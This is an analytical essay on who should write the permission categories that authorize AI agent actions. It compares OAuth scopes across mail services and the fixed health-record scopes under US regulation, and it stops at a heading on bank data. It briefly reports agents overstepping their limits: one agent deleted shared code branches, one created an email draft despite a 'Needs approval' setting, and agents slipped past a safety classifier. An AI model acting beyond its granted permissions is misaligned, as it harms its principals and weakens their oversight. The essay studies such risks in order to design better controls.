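# Who should define the shared categories used to authorize AI agent actions

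## How categories decide what an agent may do

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to act for someone by calling tools, services or websites. A language model alone produces text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as such a model joined to ordinary software that carries out what the model chooses. The person or organization an agent acts for is its principal. Agents now work in people's email, calendars, files and bank accounts, so someone has to decide what each agent may do there, a decision called authorization.

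Permission systems usually allow or block named categories of actions, recipients or purposes, such as "send email" or "delete files", rather than individual acts. Whoever writes the list of categories decides in advance which differences between acts a permission can reflect. Mail services, AI companies, trade bodies, standards bodies and governments all keep such lists, and it remains open which of them should write the list for agents.

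### The path of a request

Suppose Maya has an agent that handles her email, and she asks it to clear her inbox and send a project summary to a colleague. To send the summary, the model picks an email tool and fills in the address, subject line and text. Many services offer tools to AI applications through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how the application asks each server which tools it has and then calls one by name, and how a proxy between the two can inspect the call and stop it before it runs.

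The mail service has to establish who is making a request (authentication) and whether that party may do what it asks (authorization). *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. The distinction matters because the service can verify that a request comes from Maya's agent without knowing whether she wants this message sent.

Engineers usually divide the authorization check between two pieces of software. An enforcement point holds the request while a decision point applies the policy, which sets the categories to allow, refuse or send to a person for approval. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets a common format for the messages between them. The enforcement point sends a subject (Maya's agent), an action (send), a resource (her mailbox) and, optionally, context such as the time of day. The decision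 point returns true or false, and if it returns false, the action must not go ahead.

The specification sets the format of an authorization question but allows any string as an action's name. Its own examples include "can_read" and "extend-loan". Two mail services can therefore fully comply with the standard while using different names for the same action, such as "send_email" and "message.write".

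A single task may need several such checks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads records, may send them to an outside processing service, hands a draft to another agent for review and delivers the result. Permission for one step does not carry over to the next. Maya's agent may be allowed to open a contract in her inbox but not to quote it in a reply.

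### Action, recipient and purpose

The action is what the agent does. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) contains a ready-made permission tree for a personal agent. The tree's email branch ends in four actions: read inbox, search email, draft reply, and send email. Maya can use these to let her agent draft replies but not send them, but she can't let it write only to colleagues because "send email" covers every recipient.

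The recipient is the party that receives the data, message or money. Its importance is clearest in contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, which *PrivacyFlow* (2026) builds on. The account describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the principle under which it is passed on. Changing only the recipient can turn a proper disclosure into a violation. The "To" field does not always show who the recipient is. *PrivacyFlow* traces some leaks to calendar descriptions and group threads, which reach more people than the task called for. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's article about its coding agent, gives the example of uploading code, which is routine if the code goes to a team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one.

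Purpose is the declared reason for an act. Norms about personal data often depend on it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarizes contextual integrity as norms about who may receive data, in what form and for what purpose. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise treats delegation to an agent as a kind of contract that must state its purposes. Purpose is the hardest of these things for software to check. Maya's dentist's office might receive her phone number to confirm an appointment or to send her advertising, and the message could be identical in both cases. A mail server can read the address on the message, but it has to rely on somebody to declare the purpose.

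### What a coarse category costs

A policy makes decisions by category, so two actions in the same category always get the same decision. If "send email" is the only category for outgoing mail, the policy must either allow both a note to a coworker and a salary list sent to a stranger, or block both.

A simple model puts a price on this. Let category $k$ hold $w_k$ acts that the principal wants and $u_k$ that she does not. Blocking a wanted act costs $a$; allowing an unwanted one costs $b$. Denying the whole category then costs $a w_k$, allowing it costs $b u_k$, and the best policy takes the cheaper rule in each category. The least possible loss is

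$$L = \sum_k \min(a\,w_k,\; b\,u_k)$$

In an invented example, Maya's agent would send 85 messages in a month, 80 that she wants sent and 5 that she doesn't. Blocking a wanted message does 1 unit of harm, and letting an unwanted one through does 20.

| Category | Wanted | Unwanted | Cost of allowing | Cost of denying | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | 80 | 5 | 100 | 80 | Deny, at a loss of 80 |
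| Send email inside the firm | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 | Allow, at no loss |
| Send email outside the firm | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5 | Deny, at a loss of 5 |

When one category covers all sending, Maya's best option is to forbid it, even though she wanted nearly all of the messages sent. Splitting the category by recipient cuts the loss from 80 to 5, although the agent is no better and Maya's wishes have not changed.

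Splitting a category can never raise this minimum. Whatever rule Maya would have given the undivided category, she can give to both halves, and her loss is then what it was. The split only adds the option of treating the halves differently:

$$\min\big(a(w_1+w_2),\, b(u_1+u_2)\big) \;\ge\; \min(a w_1, b u_1) + \min(a w_2, b u_2)$$

She gains only if the two halves need different rules, so where the line falls matters a great deal. Suppose the list owner, the body that chooses and defines the categories, had split "send email" by whether a message has an attachment, with 40 wanted and 2 unwanted messages on one side and 40 wanted and 3 unwanted on the other. The best rules would then lose 40 on each side, 80 in all, so the longer list gains her nothing.

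A list of categories written once for many principals will also fit some of them better than others. Suppose a colleague of Maya's has 5 unwanted messages, all to people inside the firm. Separating recipients inside the firm from those outside reduces his loss only to 75. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets passport details go only to recognized airlines, which fails both travellers who use a specialist booking service and those who never want the details shared.

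### What a finer list costs

Under this formula, the best list would give every act its own category, but the formula omits the work of running such a list, some of which the user has to do.

Permission systems can usually ask the user instead of relying on a coarse category. If each question counts as a loss of 0.2 in attention for Maya and she always answers correctly, asking about all 85 messages gives a total loss of 17, much better than 80 for a ban. But she may not always answer correctly. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If Maya caught unwanted messages at the testers' average rate, asking about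 everything would give a loss of about 103, slightly worse than letting every message through. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to prompts, so the 13.6% figure may well be too low for someone guarding her own mailbox. Those caveats less easily explain why refusals declined over a session.

Standing rules were supposed to relieve this. Yan gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some people reviewed every action, some reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them, and some set a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. The people with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who reviewed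 every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. People probably did want some of these actions, since all 31 who were asked about a call to the airport approved it. Yan also added later recruits to the standing-rule group, which weakens the comparison, and neither study varied the number of categories. Still, the results suggest that people put off deciding even with four categories, so they may do the same with forty.

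Using categories also requires somebody, the assigner, to put each act in the right one. Yan built a proxy in which a language model labels each tool from its name, description and input fields, and tested it on 100 tools it had not seen. Its labels exactly matched the human ones for 69% of the tools. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category of action, the proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category and stopped 4% of those outside it. Yan had deliberately picked many ambiguous tools, so the proxy should do better on ordinary ones. But it labels each tool once, without looking at individual calls, so it could not tell Maya's colleagues from strangers.

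Suppose the address book Maya relies on for her split wrongly marks four of the five unwanted recipients as belonging to the firm. If she trusts the labels, she allows those four messages and her loss is 85, more than under the blunt ban she started with. The inequality above still holds, because she could have gone back to the ban if she had known about the errors, but in this case she doesn't know about them.

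Parties that use different lists also have to translate between them. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, a manual on attribute-based access control from the US standards agency, gives the example of a "Job Lead" at one organization who needs access at another, where the same role is called "Task Lead". The guide's remedy is common names or a table of equivalents, kept by a central authority. Ten organizations need 45 such tables to translate pairwise, but only ten if each translates into one common list.

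Names that differ do less harm than distinctions that vanish. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the policy records both limits correctly. The system then issues a credential that amounts to "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this breaks as

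$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

where $P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ the credentials and checks that implement it, $\mathcal{E}$ the effects those checks let through, and $\alpha$ a translation of the effects back into the policy's own terms. In words, everything the machinery allows must be something the policy permits. Maya's careful line between inside and outside is worth nothing at a service that knows only "send mail", unless some other component checks the address first.

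### Five roles

"Who controls the permission?" therefore runs several questions together. Five roles are worth keeping apart, and in Maya's case different parties could hold them.

| Role | What it settles | A possible holder in Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the list | Which categories exist and what they mean | The mail service, which offers "send email" and nothing finer |
| Assigning | Which category a given act, tool or recipient falls under | A classifier run by the AI company |
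| Setting the rule | Whether a category is allowed, refused or sent for approval | Maya, who picks "ask" |
| Enforcing | Whether the act actually goes ahead | A proxy that holds the message until she answers |
| Changing the list | How categories come and go, and who can object | The mail service, at its next release |

In security engineering, NIST already separates the authorities that supply attributes (such as a security office for clearances and a personnel office for names) from the people who write policy and from the software that makes and enforces access decisions. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) distinguishes nine kinds of authority over an automated act, including the power to decide under the current rules and the power to change those rules. In its account, one party may hold several kinds.

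Someone who holds only one role may have little control over what an agent does. When Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents in May and June 2026, they set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the request had been tagged as needing no approval. Software under the company's control had exempted the request from the user's rule, and the user could not prevent this without cutting off the tool.

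Assignment can be just as decisive when categories in a list overlap. The permission tree in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* has entries called "send email" and "email contacts", and a message to a saved contact could plausibly go under either. If Maya allows one and refuses the other, the assigner decides whether the agent may send the message.

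A category can also come to cover different actions while its wording stays the same. Zhou and Zhang point to a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service. Its name and input fields stay the same, but every permission granted for it now covers a disclosure that nobody approved. Openly editing a list of categories raises a related problem, because earlier permissions were granted under the old meanings. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, numbers the versions of its vocabulary and forbids a new version from silently changing the identity of anything already signed.

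### Who might own the list

The service has the most direct claim to define the categories because it built the operations and knows what they do. NIST also starts from the premise that owners of a resource have the authority to decide who may do what with it. Services usually define their own OAuth scopes, the text labels that name the permissions an access token carries.

An AI company or platform sees what an agent does across all the services it uses, including its mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of such mistakes, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. A platform can also give each term the same meaning everywhere. To do this, *OpenAgenet* would have a single root platform maintain the vocabulary for everyone.

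An industry body brings together the firms that know which distinctions matter in their trade, and it can get them to use the same terms. Critics fear standards capture, in which parties with a stake in a standard control it at the expense of others it affects.

Open standards bodies can offer a procedure that outsiders can follow and contest. Before *Authorization API 1.0* became final, the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification* (2025) announced 60 days of public review, to be followed by a 14-day vote of the foundation's members.

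A government can require firms to use a shared list of categories, even if they would rather keep their own. It can also act for people who are affected by an agent's conduct but have no say in industry decisions, such as the person whose details are in Maya's mail.

Only the user knows which messages are wanted, because $w_k$ and $u_k$ are facts about Maya. But there is little evidence on users owning the list of categories. The participants in Yan's study set the rules, but Yan had chosen the four categories. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that research designs and commercial products differ sharply even on who is expected to write the rules. For example, policies that a model drafts and a person reviews appear in four papers but no products.

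Another view is that nobody needs to own a shared list, because a model can read plain-language instructions and judge each act. Maya would write "don't send anything about clients outside the firm without checking with me", and the model would decide which messages need her approval. Several research systems accept policies in this form. In early 2025, South and colleagues thought relying on this alone was too risky, because a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts and instructions can conflict. They proposed that a model turn such instructions into structured rules for the user to review.

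Models have since become much better at judging actions. In the test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier engineering account, gives error rates on real work. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped. As an illustration only, applying those rates to Maya's mail would give a loss of about 17, compared with 80 for the coarse list and 5 for the well-chosen split. Fifty-two cases from coding sessions are weak evidence for any figure about email. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

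This classifier also relies on categories. Its instructions contain more than twenty default block rules in four groups, and a section where users can specify what counts as inside their environment and what counts as external, a distinction much like the one that helped Maya. Defenders of the plain-language view can reply that this list is private to one product, so nobody else has to agree to it. But *Faramesh* (2026) argues that once organizations have to share, verify or replay each other's authorization decisions, they need some common terms for stating them. If Maya's agent instructs her bank to make a payment, and the bank must later show that she authorized that payment to that recipient, the bank will not be able to check this from her AI company's private reading of her instructions alone.

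## OAuth scopes: every service names its own permissions

Outside programs usually get access to a user's account through OAuth, a protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. OAuth standardizes how services grant permissions but lets each service name its own.

### From request to token

Before OAuth, a printing service that needed Maya's photos would ask for her password to the photo site. As Hardt explained in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012), this gave the printing service far more access than it needed. Maya could cut it off only by changing her password, which also cut off every other program that used it. Under OAuth, the printing service instead receives an access token, a string that represents limited access for a limited time.

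If Maya connects her email agent to Gmail, the grant runs as follows.

1. The agent's developer registers the agent with Google's authorization server, the software that issues tokens, and receives an identifier for it.
2. The agent sends Maya's browser to that server with the identifier, a return address and the scopes it wants.
3. The server checks that it is dealing with Maya, usually by having her log in, and shows a consent screen that describes the scopes. She agrees or refuses.
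4. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code, which should expire within ten minutes.
5. The agent trades the code for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, which it can use later to obtain new access tokens.
6. The agent attaches the access token to each request. Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request, then carries out the request or refuses it.

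Maya decides once, at step 3, whether to grant the scopes. If she does, the server allows any action within them without prompting her again, so what each scope covers matters a great deal.

A scope is a short string, such as gmail.send, that adds to the access an agent is requesting. Section 3.3 of Hardt's specification says that the strings are case-sensitive and that their order doesn't matter. Its only sentence on their meaning is "The strings are defined by the authorization server." The server should document its scopes, and it may grant less access than the agent requested if it tells the agent. The specification sets up public registries of approved names for token types, parameters, response types and error codes, but not for scopes.

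This suited the programs of 2012. The printing service's developers knew which photo site they were writing for, so they could read its documentation and copy the right strings into their code without learning what another site called the same permission. Hardt acknowledged that developers would have to configure each client by hand for a particular server, and expected later standards to remove that need.

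An agent may pick a service during a task. *Resource Token Response Parameter*, a March 2026 draft for the IETF, covers clients that learn a service's address while running and then look up its authorization server, with no earlier relationship between the two. In that case, no developer has read the service's list of permissions in advance.

### Where three services draw their lines

Gmail, Microsoft Graph (the programming interface to Outlook mail, files and other Microsoft products) and the workplace chat service Slack all let programs read, send and delete messages, but each names those permissions differently. Google lists its Gmail scopes with a one-line description of each. Microsoft builds its names from a resource, an operation and an optional limit, as in `Files.Read.All`. Slack pairs a kind of object with an action, as in `chat:write`, which has two variants in Slack's current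 reference.

| Act | Gmail | Microsoft Graph | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read messages | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read | channels:history, groups:history, im:history or mpim:history, depending on the type of conversation |
| Save a draft without power to send | None | Mail.ReadWrite | — |
| Send or post | gmail.send | Mail.Send | chat:write |
| Delete | gmail.modify to move to the trash; only the full-access scope to delete permanently at once | Mail.ReadWrite | In the older chat:write:bot, together with posting and editing |

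For an email agent, the biggest difference is that Microsoft Graph's scopes can let it save drafts without letting it send them, while Google's can't. Google's gmail.compose covers both managing drafts and sending, as does every broader Gmail scope that allows composing. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for a tool that connects AI models to Outlook, explains that the tool requests Graph's Mail.ReadWrite scope to read mail and save drafts. The tool doesn't request Mail.Send, so a person has to send each message from Outlook.

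The same permission also lets Unique's tool delete, though its stated uses are only reading and drafting, because Microsoft's ReadWrite operation normally covers reading, creating, updating and deleting. Google separates moving items to the trash from permanently deleting them, which only its broadest scope allows. Slack's page for the older *chat:write:bot* scope lists the methods for posting, updating, scheduling and deleting messages together. This is consistent with Slack's *legacy oauth scopes*, which defines "write" as modifying a resource in any way.

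The word "read" also means different things on different services. Mail.Read lets a program read the text of Maya's email. On Slack, channels:read gives information about channels, and a program needs channels:history to see the messages in them, according to Informatica's *Scopes in Slack*, which describes the company's own connector. A policy that allowed every scope with "read" in its name would expose the text of her email but little more than a channel list on Slack.

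Permission names can also be inconsistent within one company. According to Microsoft's full permissions reference, Printer.ReadWrite.All lets an app read and update printers but not create or delete them, so a reader who relied on the general meaning of ReadWrite would misunderstand it.

### Which scopes are really missing

Google's list of Gmail permissions includes gmail.readonly, which permits reading without sending, and gmail.send, which permits sending without reading. This contradicts the occasional complaint that Gmail makes a program take full access or none. Sometimes the software connecting a user to Gmail requests more access than the user needs. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a forum post, a user of the automation tool n8n needed only gmail.send for email, but Google had also detected requests for gmail.readonly, gmail.modify, gmail.compose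 and full access. The user suspected that n8n was adding them. If so, Google offered the permission this user needed, but n8n's developers had not limited their requests to it.

Other gaps are real. The gmail.readonly scope gives access to the entire mailbox. The vendor Enprivacy's setup guide, *Gmail (OAuth flow)*, describes it as the narrowest scope for reading full messages, since gmail.metadata returns only headers and labels. Enprivacy says it limits its own queries instead, so the customer relies on the vendor's software for a restriction that Google doesn't enforce. Google does offer narrower scopes for add-ons, but they apply only while the user is running or interacting with the add-on, so they are of little use to an agent that works while Maya is away.

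Google's list also has no scope for one sender, one label or one set of recipients. Its gmail.send scope puts all outgoing mail in a single category, the same one that worked badly for Maya in the earlier example.

Google also sorts its scopes into three tiers, non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted, and reviews apps that request the higher tiers more strictly. It rates gmail.send as sensitive and gmail.readonly as restricted. An app that stores restricted data on servers or transmits it through them has to pass a security assessment. The tiers are based on how much user data a scope exposes, which is a sensible concern for a company that holds the data. But the serious error in Maya's example was a message to the wrong person, and Google puts gmail.send, the scope that permits it, in a lower tier than gmail.readonly.

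### One task, three grants

Suppose Maya asks her agent to read a client's message in Gmail, save a summary to her Microsoft files and post a notice for a colleague in their project's Slack channel. She has to grant the agent permission separately for each service.

| Step | Scope | What else the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the client's message | gmail.readonly | Read every other message in the mailbox, and its settings |
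| Save the summary | Files.ReadWrite | Read, change or delete her other files |
| Notify the colleague | chat:write | Post any text in any channel that its bot has joined |

Some of this excess is avoidable. Microsoft's naming pattern includes AppFolder, which limits an app to a folder set aside for it. This would protect Maya's other files, though she would have to look for her summaries in that folder. Slack's chat:write scope doesn't limit who receives a bot's messages, but Salesforce's *Permission Scopes* notes that bots may post only in channels where they are members, so whoever adds the bot to channels limits its recipients. A developer can remove that limit for public channels by requesting chat:write.public, which lets an app post in all of them without joining, according to Practicalli's *Slack Scopes Overview*.

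An agent can also combine permissions from different services. If it can read any email and post any text, it can copy a client's confidential message into a Slack channel with two hundred members. Google would record a permitted read, and Slack would record a permitted post. Neither company has a category for moving information from Gmail to Slack, and neither could easily enforce one, because each handles only one of the two steps.

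In all three grants, the company that runs the service holds most of the five roles. It writes the list of scopes, decides which scope each operation requires and enforces those requirements. It can also revise the list, and OAuth gives outsiders no procedure for contesting a definition. The agent's developer chooses which scopes to request. Maya or her firm's administrator then sets the rule, mostly by accepting or refusing the developer's request.

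Even this control covers only requests made through a service's programming interface. An agent that operates a website by clicking through its pages bypasses scopes, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation. South judges that OAuth works well for agents within a single trust domain, such as one company's internal tools, when the user is present. It may fall short when agents cross domains or work on their own for long periods.

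### A standard container for finer requests

Scopes work badly for a request such as "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A", since a bank can't publish a separate string for every amount and payee. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, IETF RFC 9396) lets a client send a structured object instead. Every object has a type, such as "payment_initiation", which determines what else the object may contain. The standard also defines common fields, including "actions" for what the client wants to do, "locations" for the servers where it wants to do it, and "datatypes" for the kinds of data involved. A payment type can add its own fields for the amount, the currency and the creditor's account. The authorization server uses these details to ask for the user's consent, and the bank can then enforce them.

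If the common fields hold several values, the client is asking for every combination of them:

$$\text{rights requested} = \text{actions} \times \text{locations} \times \text{datatypes}$$

When a client sends one object with the actions "read" and "write", one location, and the datatypes "contacts" and "photos", it requests 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 rights. A client that only wants to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects, one for each right. If its developer puts everything into one object for convenience, the client can also change the user's contacts.

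An agent could use such an object to ask for permission to write to one named recipient if the mail service had defined a type with a recipient field. RFC 9396 doesn't define one. The authorization server controls what each type means, the service's own interface determines which values the common fields accept, and designers may ignore the common fields. A server must also reject any type it doesn't recognize. An agent therefore can't assume that one bank's payment object will work at another bank.

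Lodderstedt and colleagues left the contents open because permissions can relate to each other differently from one service to another. At one service "write" may include "read", while at another the two may be separate, and an "admin" privilege may or may not cover both. They conclude that there can be no standard method for comparing two arbitrary requests. This seriously limits anyone supervising an agent across services, because software that checks whether the agent is asking for more access than it had yesterday needs to know each service's private rules.

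*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a June draft from Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes that clients automatically look up descriptions of a server's types instead of relying on private arrangements. An agent could then find out what a bank expects in a payment request, but two banks could still describe the same payment quite differently.

### What the 2026 proposals would change

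Several drafts before the IETF's OAuth working group now concern agents, but none is a standard yet. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an August draft whose authors work mainly at China Mobile and Huawei, collects cases that OAuth handles badly. In one, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a Saturday picnic. On Tuesday the assistant requests two scopes, parks.book and calendar.write, and the consent screen doesn't mention the picnic, the park or the fee. It may be worse if an earlier grant already covers booking, because then no screen appears and the agent can spend her money without her approving that booking.

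More detailed scopes would not solve this by themselves. Chen and colleagues expect that a home with hundreds of devices would need thousands of scopes if every capability had its own, far too many for a consent screen. Ordinary scopes also can't carry conditions such as "weekdays at 7 a.m." or "no more than 100 papers an hour". A service could invent a string for each condition, but it would need a new one whenever a user wanted a different time or limit.

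*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of consent screens. Each tool's description can include the scopes the tool needs. The agent plans its task, gathers the scopes for all the steps, removes duplicates and asks once. If the task needs drive.read, drive.write and calendar.write, and the service has defined drive.write to include drive.read, the agent requests only drive.write and calendar.write. The draft relies on each service to define such relationships. It combines scopes only within one authorization domain, roughly the permissions that a single authorization server can grant, so Maya's task would still produce three consent screens, one each from Google, Microsoft and Slack.

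Jia and Peng recognize the risks that the agent holds every permission throughout the task and possibly after it, and that users may approve a long list without understanding it. They recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step, revoking it at the end and grouping the scopes by step on the consent screen. Anthropic found that testers refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, which gives some support to asking less often, but we can't infer from this how carefully people would read one long request.

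The working group held online meetings in September 2026 and planned more for October. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes them as a review of whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold, partly because software agents now act with less human involvement. The meeting on 14 September dealt with tying a token to a cryptographic key, so that someone who steals the token can't use it. That would protect Maya against a thief, but it wouldn't narrow her own agent's scopes.

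In July 2025, White (2025), who had helped propose an agent protocol called AAuth, argued on the group's mailing list for plain-language descriptions of scopes, so that a model could determine which ones to request. Nick Watson of Google replied that the RFC 9728 standard already provided plain-language descriptions of services' interfaces, and asked what scope descriptions would add. White answered that they would help the model decide whether to request a scope and give services a standard way to present scopes to users outside the usual screen.

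Gmail's list supports White on the first point. Four of its scopes allow an unattended program to send mail: gmail.send, gmail.compose, gmail.modify and the full-access scope. A model given only the information that Gmail can send messages has no basis for choosing the narrowest. But each service would still write its descriptions in its own terms. Even if one model translated well between them, another might translate differently, and there would be no agreed definition to settle which was right.

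### The case for local naming

The best argument for letting each service name its own permissions is that the company running it knows what its operations do. Google distinguishes between moving a Gmail message to the trash and deleting it permanently. This matters because a user can recover a message from the trash, and a general "delete" category would cover both actions. Microsoft has a permission, AiEnterpriseInteraction.Read.All, for reading a company's interactions with AI. Few other services would need that category, and Microsoft would gain little by waiting for a committee to approve it.

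A service that defines its own permissions can also restrict them quickly. Microsoft's servers now reject any attempt to grant some high-risk Graph permissions to an agent's identity. Microsoft could impose this block as soon as it judged the risk too high, while an international standards group might have spent a year deciding which permissions counted as high-risk.

These are strong reasons to let companies define permissions specific to their products. They are weaker reasons for actions that many services share, such as reading, sending and deleting messages. If each company names these actions separately, the companies don't have to agree on terms, but whoever builds or supervises the agent has to translate between them. A developer can do this by hand for three services. If an agent finds services as it runs, its model has to interpret each new list of permissions, and Microsoft's printer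 permission shows that a reasonable guess from a name can be wrong.

A company may also know its own service well and still not offer the choices its users want. Chen and colleagues describe Charlie, who subscribes to a database of academic papers. He may want the database's built-in AI to process his library but not an outside agent, or the other way round. OAuth lets him refuse the outside agent but gives him no equivalent control over the built-in AI, which usually runs inside the application and never has to request a token. A database company that competes with outside agents has little incentive to add that control.

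Services could use shared categories for common acts alongside their own. When several servers will use the same type, Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that its designer give it a unique name, such as a web address the designer controls. Mail companies could agree on a type for sending messages, with a field for permitted recipients, and keep their own scopes for everything else. OAuth allows this but gives them no particular reason to do it, whereas regulators have given companies in health care and banking a reason.

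## Health records and bank accounts: permission lists fixed under regulation

In the United States, an app can request a patient's laboratory results with the same permission string at most hospitals. Banks in the UK and Australia also share fixed lists of permissions for account data. In all three countries, a specialist body wrote the list, and a public authority gave firms a strong reason or a legal duty to support it.

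### A common grammar for medical records

US hospitals open their electronic records to outside apps mainly through SMART on FHIR. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a data standard from Health Level Seven International (HL7), a nonprofit standards organization. It divides a medical record into types of item called resources, such as Observation, Immunization and Appointment. Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital created SMART so that one app could work with any hospital's software, according to *The Power of Patient Engagement With Electronic Health Records as Research Participants*. HL7 later adopted SMART's method of launching apps as a standard.

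SMART uses OAuth but fixes the meaning of the scopes, which OAuth leaves to each service. HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities*, part of its guide for US systems, gives the pattern:

`<patient|user|system>/<resource>.<c|r|u|d|s>[?param=value]`

The first word determines whose data the app can access: one patient's, whatever a logged-in user such as a nurse may see, or the data open to a program that runs without a user. The resource type comes next, followed by letters that stand for create, read, update, delete and search. So `patient/Observation.rs` lets an app read and search one patient's observations, which include laboratory results, vital signs and survey answers. An optional ending can restrict the scope to one category, such as laboratory results.

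The five letters can form 31 combinations, so three prefixes and 30 resource types give 3 × 30 × 31 = 2,790 possible scopes, not counting narrower categories. The compulsory list is far shorter. HL7's current draft requires certified systems to support reading and searching for 30 resource types and eight narrower categories, three for conditions and five for observations. None of the compulsory scopes lets an app create, change or delete anything, so an agent can count on a standard way to read Maya's appointments but not to book one.

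The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires certified health software to let consumers reach their records "without special effort", as *Beyond One-Off Integrations* explains. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that runs the certification program, turned this requirement into a detailed test. ONC's *Standardized API for patient and population services* (2025) requires support for version 2.0.0 of the SMART guide by 31 December 2025. A certified server must also issue refresh tokens that last at least three months to apps that can store them securely, and must cut off an app within an hour if the patient asks.

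ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* acknowledges that the office itself does not require developers to certify their software. But hospitals need certified software to avoid lower payments under Medicare's Promoting Interoperability program, so a company that sells to hospitals has little choice but to get certified.

Under this arrangement, HL7 writes the scopes through ballots and comments, and ONC decides which edition applies. ONC's rules can become inconsistent with HL7's guides. For example, ONC's 2024 rule mentioned a "Clinical Test" category of observations, but HL7 points out that its guide has no such category. HL7 published version 2.0.0 of the SMART guide in late 2021, four years before the deadline for using it. To shorten such delays, ONC approves some newer editions for voluntary use, including version 2.2.0.

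ONC is now cutting back the rest of the program. Its October 2026 rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises another seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The rule's table of contents does not list the standardized interface among the criteria to be changed. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC makes FHIR interfaces the foundation for future requirements, which it wants to extend beyond reading. It also expects developers to combine FHIR with newer standards, such as the Model Context Protocol. If ONC does extend the requirements, HL7's members will have to decide how finely to divide the actions that change a record.

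### The same request at two providers

Suppose Maya asks her agent to chart her cholesterol using results from a hospital and a private clinic. The agent sends both the same request, `patient/Observation.rs` limited to the laboratory category. Both servers must recognize the request and must not treat it as permission to see her other observations. The hospital and clinic can still differ in other ways.

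| Point | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes the agent may request | Any that the server offers | Only those its developer listed at registration |
| Wording on the consent screen | "Lab results" | "Tests and measurements" |
| Cholesterol reading from a finger-prick test | Filed as laboratory | Filed under another category |
| Doctor's notes on the results | A scope for clinical notes | Only a scope for all documents |

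HL7 permits each of these differences in access and wording. A server may restrict an app to the scopes it registered for, the text patients see does not have to match the official categories, and HL7 recommends but does not require the scope for clinical notes. If Maya's agent also needs the doctor's notes, she can grant access to only those at the hospital, but at the clinic she has to grant access to every document in her file.

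The problem with the finger-prick reading is how it gets assigned to a category. Staff and software at each provider label the observations, and the clinic's server releases those whose label matches the scope. If a reading has the wrong label, the server would leave it out of the chart even while enforcing the permission perfectly, and the agent might not notice.

An observation can also belong to several categories. Under HL7's guide, a scope for one category covers every item in it, whatever other categories the item has. If a clinic files Maya's answer about running short of food under both "survey" and "social determinants of health", she discloses it by allowing surveys, even if she refuses "social determinants of health".

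A shared permission doesn't guarantee usable data. *Registry Forge*, a project that collected records with patients' authorization, downloaded structured files, older clinical documents and narrative attachments in formats that varied by vendor. The developers had to decode and combine them before anyone could review the results.

SMART scopes describe the data an app may fetch from the hospital's server, but they also have no field for whom the app may pass that data to or why. US medical privacy law generally does not cover a record once it is in an app that the patient chose independently, so Maya has to rely on the app's own promises and on general consumer law.

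### Two national lists for bank data

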